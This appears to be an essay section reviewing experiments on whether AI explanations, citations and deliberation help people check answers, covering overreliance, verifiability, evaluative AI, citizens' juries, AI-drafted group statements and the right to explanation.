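To help people deliberate, an explanation has to give reasons they can test and sources they can look up. If a chatbot tells the tenant that her landlord owes her 60 days' notice and quotes the clause in her lease, she can read the clause before she answers the landlord. An attribution score of 3.5 for the same clause may be faithful, but she can't use it to check whether 60 days is right. Even a good explanation only helps if people use it to check the answer, and experiments show they often don't.

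### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Most of these experiments measure how people respond to a model's mistakes and to its correct answers:

overreliance = wrong recommendations that people accept / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = right recommendations that people reject / all right recommendations

Early studies found that people made better decisions when a model explained its recommendations, but the models were usually far more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone scored 87.0%. Participants could have improved just by agreeing with the model more often.

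Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore used models about as accurate as their participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The models got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 of those who passed a screening test took part in each version of each task.

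Some participants saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for a review or a short written argument for a logic question. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% with an explanation of the recommended answer added. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly canceled out.

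Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from these obvious errors to rely on the model less.

Explanations written by a person were not significantly better than the automatic ones. The researchers also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer.

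### When checking takes little effort

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose a model classifies a maze as solvable and highlights a path out. Anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze. But if a model labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest to discover that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

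The paper lists 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanations didn't allow verification. In 21 of those, people working with the model failed to beat the better of the person and the model working alone. In the other three they did beat it, but they could also do so without explanations. In all five tasks where the explanations did allow verification, people working with the model outperformed both the person and the model alone.

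This pattern may be less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and at least one of the five successes is disputable. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that success, a trivia experiment, as one where the human-AI team did not outperform the model.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests the idea more directly, using mazes. In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not in easy or medium ones. Checking a highlighted path saves little effort when the maze is easy to solve anyway.

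When the AI described the path in words ("left, left, up, right"), which made it harder to follow, people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about whether checking is worth the effort, so designers can reduce it by making checks easier.

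But these mazes were unusually favorable to explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the mistake. In practice, an explanation can look flawless even when the answer is wrong. Nobody can verify in advance whether a borrower will repay a loan, so an explanation of that prediction can at best reveal an obvious flaw, such as a salary that belongs to someone else.

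Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness. This seems right for the tenant. If the lease says 60 days, she can act on that even if the model answered from memory and found the clause afterward. In the terms used for citations, she needs support but not dependence. Faithfulness becomes more important when she can't check the answer, or when she wants to know whether the model will be reliable next time.

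### Citations that nobody opens

A citation should make an answer easy to check because it tells the reader where to look. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Some participants got links from a web search for pages that matched the answer, while others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

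Adding citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Making the citations random lowered trust by about 0.27 points. Together these estimates imply that people still trusted answers with random citations slightly more than answers with none, by about 0.13 points. The effect is small, but irrelevant links shouldn't raise trust at all.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. That number overstates how often they read the sources, because Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. Answers whose random citations had been checked averaged 7.55 for trust, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing the address may have removed the extra trust that random citations otherwise gained, but people who already doubted an answer may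 also have been more likely to look.

The study measured trust and did not test whether people made worse decisions. Still, it suggests that a citation can reassure people who never use it, which is a problem because many citations do not support the answer.

### Evidence for and against each option

Giving people a recommendation may itself discourage deliberation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two hypothetical friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, without giving you an answer. Miller argues that most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, and that this makes people fixate on one option. He proposes "evaluative AI", which works like Prudence and lets people choose which options to examine.

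When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Their preference is weak evidence of which friend would help them more. Miller also cites an experiment in which people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance. He recommends evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider, so it wouldn't suit a bank employee who processes hundreds of small loans a day.

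Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with house prices. Participants had to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. For each possible price range h, a model scored each feature x of the house by its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive score counts in favor of that price range and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 15% of the others. Excellent construction is then four times as common among high-priced houses, for a weight of log 4, or about 1.4. If a poor location is half as common among them, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.7. The model treats the features as independent, so the weights add up to 0.7, which is log 2, and the two features together double the odds of a high price. If a third of all houses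 are high-priced, the odds rise from 1:2 to 1:1, and the probability becomes 50%. (These figures are invented.)

The 302 participants each judged 12 houses, and the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without the prediction. Participants assigned a likelihood to each price range. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between these likelihoods and the truth, so a lower score is better.

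| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three price ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with a right prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The third group made the best judgments and took about as long as the others. This supports Miller's proposal, but the result depends partly on how often the model was wrong. Compared with the first group, the third was 21 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong prediction and 7 points more likely to depart from a right one. With a model that is right half the time, the gain outweighs the loss. If the model were right about 90 of 100 houses and people behaved the same way, they would follow about two fewer wrong predictions but depart from about six more right ones. People might well behave differently with a better model, but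 the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI would help them use one.

Hiding the prediction doesn't remove the model's influence, because the evidence comes from the same model. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was actually high. Le and colleagues leave the problem of misleading evidence to future work. Participants could see that the model counted a feature against a high price, but they couldn't look up the sales behind that score.

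### Discussing points of disagreement

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, keep the recommendation but let people argue with it piece by piece. In their test, participants predicted whether a university would admit a graduate applicant:

1. The participant says how much each part of the profile, such as grades or research experience, raises or lowers the applicant's chances.
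2. The AI shows its own numbers next to the participant's.
3. They discuss the parts on which they disagree. A language model conducts the conversation, but it draws its evidence from a separate prediction model and that model's training data.
4. Both can revise their numbers, and the participant makes the final prediction.

Participants can use these explanations to reject one reason without rejecting the whole recommendation. The prediction model added 11 percentage points for applicants from the US and subtracted 4 for those from Asia, because of biases in its training data. A participant who considered this unfair could object to the country score and still accept the model's score for the applicant's grades.

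The AI revises its number for a part of the profile with the formula

new opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

where U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is the strength of the person's argument as judged by the software. Suppose the AI thinks that an applicant's grades add 20 points and the participant thinks they add nothing. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, both opinions get equal weight and the AI moves to 10. This makes the discussion feel responsive, but it means that a persuasive participant can move the AI even when she is wrong. If the AI gives way, she shouldn't take that as independent evidence that she was right.

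Of the 153 participants, 48 deliberated with the AI, 51 got an ordinary recommendation with feature scores, and 54 had no AI. Those who deliberated were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who got feature scores. The deliberation group also accepted fewer of the wrong recommendations (47%, compared with 65%), while underreliance was about the same in both groups (32% and 29%).

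However, the people who deliberated did not do significantly better than those with no AI. Deliberation seems mostly to have protected them from bad advice, since the researchers had picked hard cases on which the AI was right only half the time. Each participant judged just four applicants, so it is unclear whether people would keep up this much discussion in a job that required it every day. Ma and colleagues call the study exploratory and suggest that deliberation may be unnecessary when either the person or the AI is very good at the task.

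### Groups and questions without a verifiable answer

Groups often solve problems better than their average member, and Fok and Weld connect this to verification. They draw on psychological research into "demonstrability", which means a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. For this to happen, the members need a shared language or set of rules, enough information to solve the problem, and enough knowledge to recognize a correct solution. The member who found the solution also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

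A mathematical proof can meet these conditions. Whether a hospital should use a system it can't explain is a different sort of question, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what matters most. An explanation can inform that discussion, but no one can verify the answer the way they could verify a proof.

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Van der Veer and colleagues asked two citizens' juries to compare three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question and discuss it before voting. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days in the UK. The jurors considered two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, and two non-medical uses, in recruitment and criminal justice.

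For the medical uses, the jurors favored accuracy over explainability. For the other two, they considered explainability at least as important as accuracy. Those who favored accuracy pointed to the effects of wrong decisions and to more efficient services. Those who favored explainability said explanations help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find and correct.

The distinction makes sense, because a patient having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant may want to know what to do differently next time. But 36 people can't establish what the public thinks, and the jurors didn't have to determine how accurate the systems were. In practice, someone has to measure that accuracy, and explanations can help expose a system that scores well for the wrong reasons.

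### Tracing a group statement to its members

An AI system can also take part in a group's deliberation by drafting the group's conclusions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question of public policy. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The software combines the predicted rankings to select a statement. The members then criticize it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

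In experiments by Tessler and colleagues with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and group members' views often moved closer together after the deliberation. The researchers compared embeddings of the texts and found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

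A group member might reasonably ask whether and how her opinion affected the group's statement. Comparing embeddings only measures how similar the two are, and the group's approval doesn't settle the question either, because people may endorse a statement that leaves out their reasons.

A removal test could show whether a group statement depended on one participant's opinion. Suppose five residents discuss closing their street to cars, and one of them worries about her father, who can't walk far. The group statement supports the closure as long as disabled residents can still drive in. Because the wording varies by chance, the organizers could generate the statement several times with her opinion and several times without it. If the exception appears in nine of ten drafts with her opinion and in one of ten without it, it depended on her opinion. If another resident had raised the same point,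 the organizers would have to remove both opinions together.

Comparing her opinion with the statement could miss her influence. The system selects the statement partly by predicting how she would rank it, so her opinion could lead it to reject a draft even if none of her words appear in the final version. The statement could also contain a claim that nobody in the group made, for example that the closure would help local shops, because the language model learned from its training data that people often say this.

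The residents could catch that kind of addition by reading the five opinions next to the statement. With thousands of participants, they would need links from each sentence to the opinions behind it. Like other citations, these links could show that an opinion supports a sentence, but not that the sentence depended on it. Publishing the opinions could expose people who hold unpopular views, so the organizers might have to remove names and other identifying details, such as the remark about the resident's father.

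### Whether people are owed reasons

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that institutions owe people explanations because people need them to look after their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. A loan applicant needs to know the rules in advance so that she can plan, and she needs to know afterward how the bank applied them so that she can object to a mistake. On this view, a bank whose secret model makes accurate decisions may still wrong its customers by leaving them unable to plan or object.

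One reply is that reliable outcomes can be enough. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They had good evidence that it worked, and withholding it until someone could explain it would have harmed patients. The jurors' preference for accuracy in medicine fits this argument.

The reply is strongest where someone can measure the outcomes and the person affected cares about little else. It is weaker in lending, because a bank can see which of its borrowers repay but normally doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't easily measure how often its refusals are wrong. Even if the bank had a very good track record, an applicant couldn't learn from it that the bank had entered her salary incorrectly.

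Reliability is even less help to the residents deciding about their street. They could later count accidents or ask shopkeepers about their sales, but those numbers wouldn't settle how to weigh quieter evenings against a longer walk for someone's father. If the group statement is supposed to represent them, they need to see whose reasons it includes and whether any are missing.
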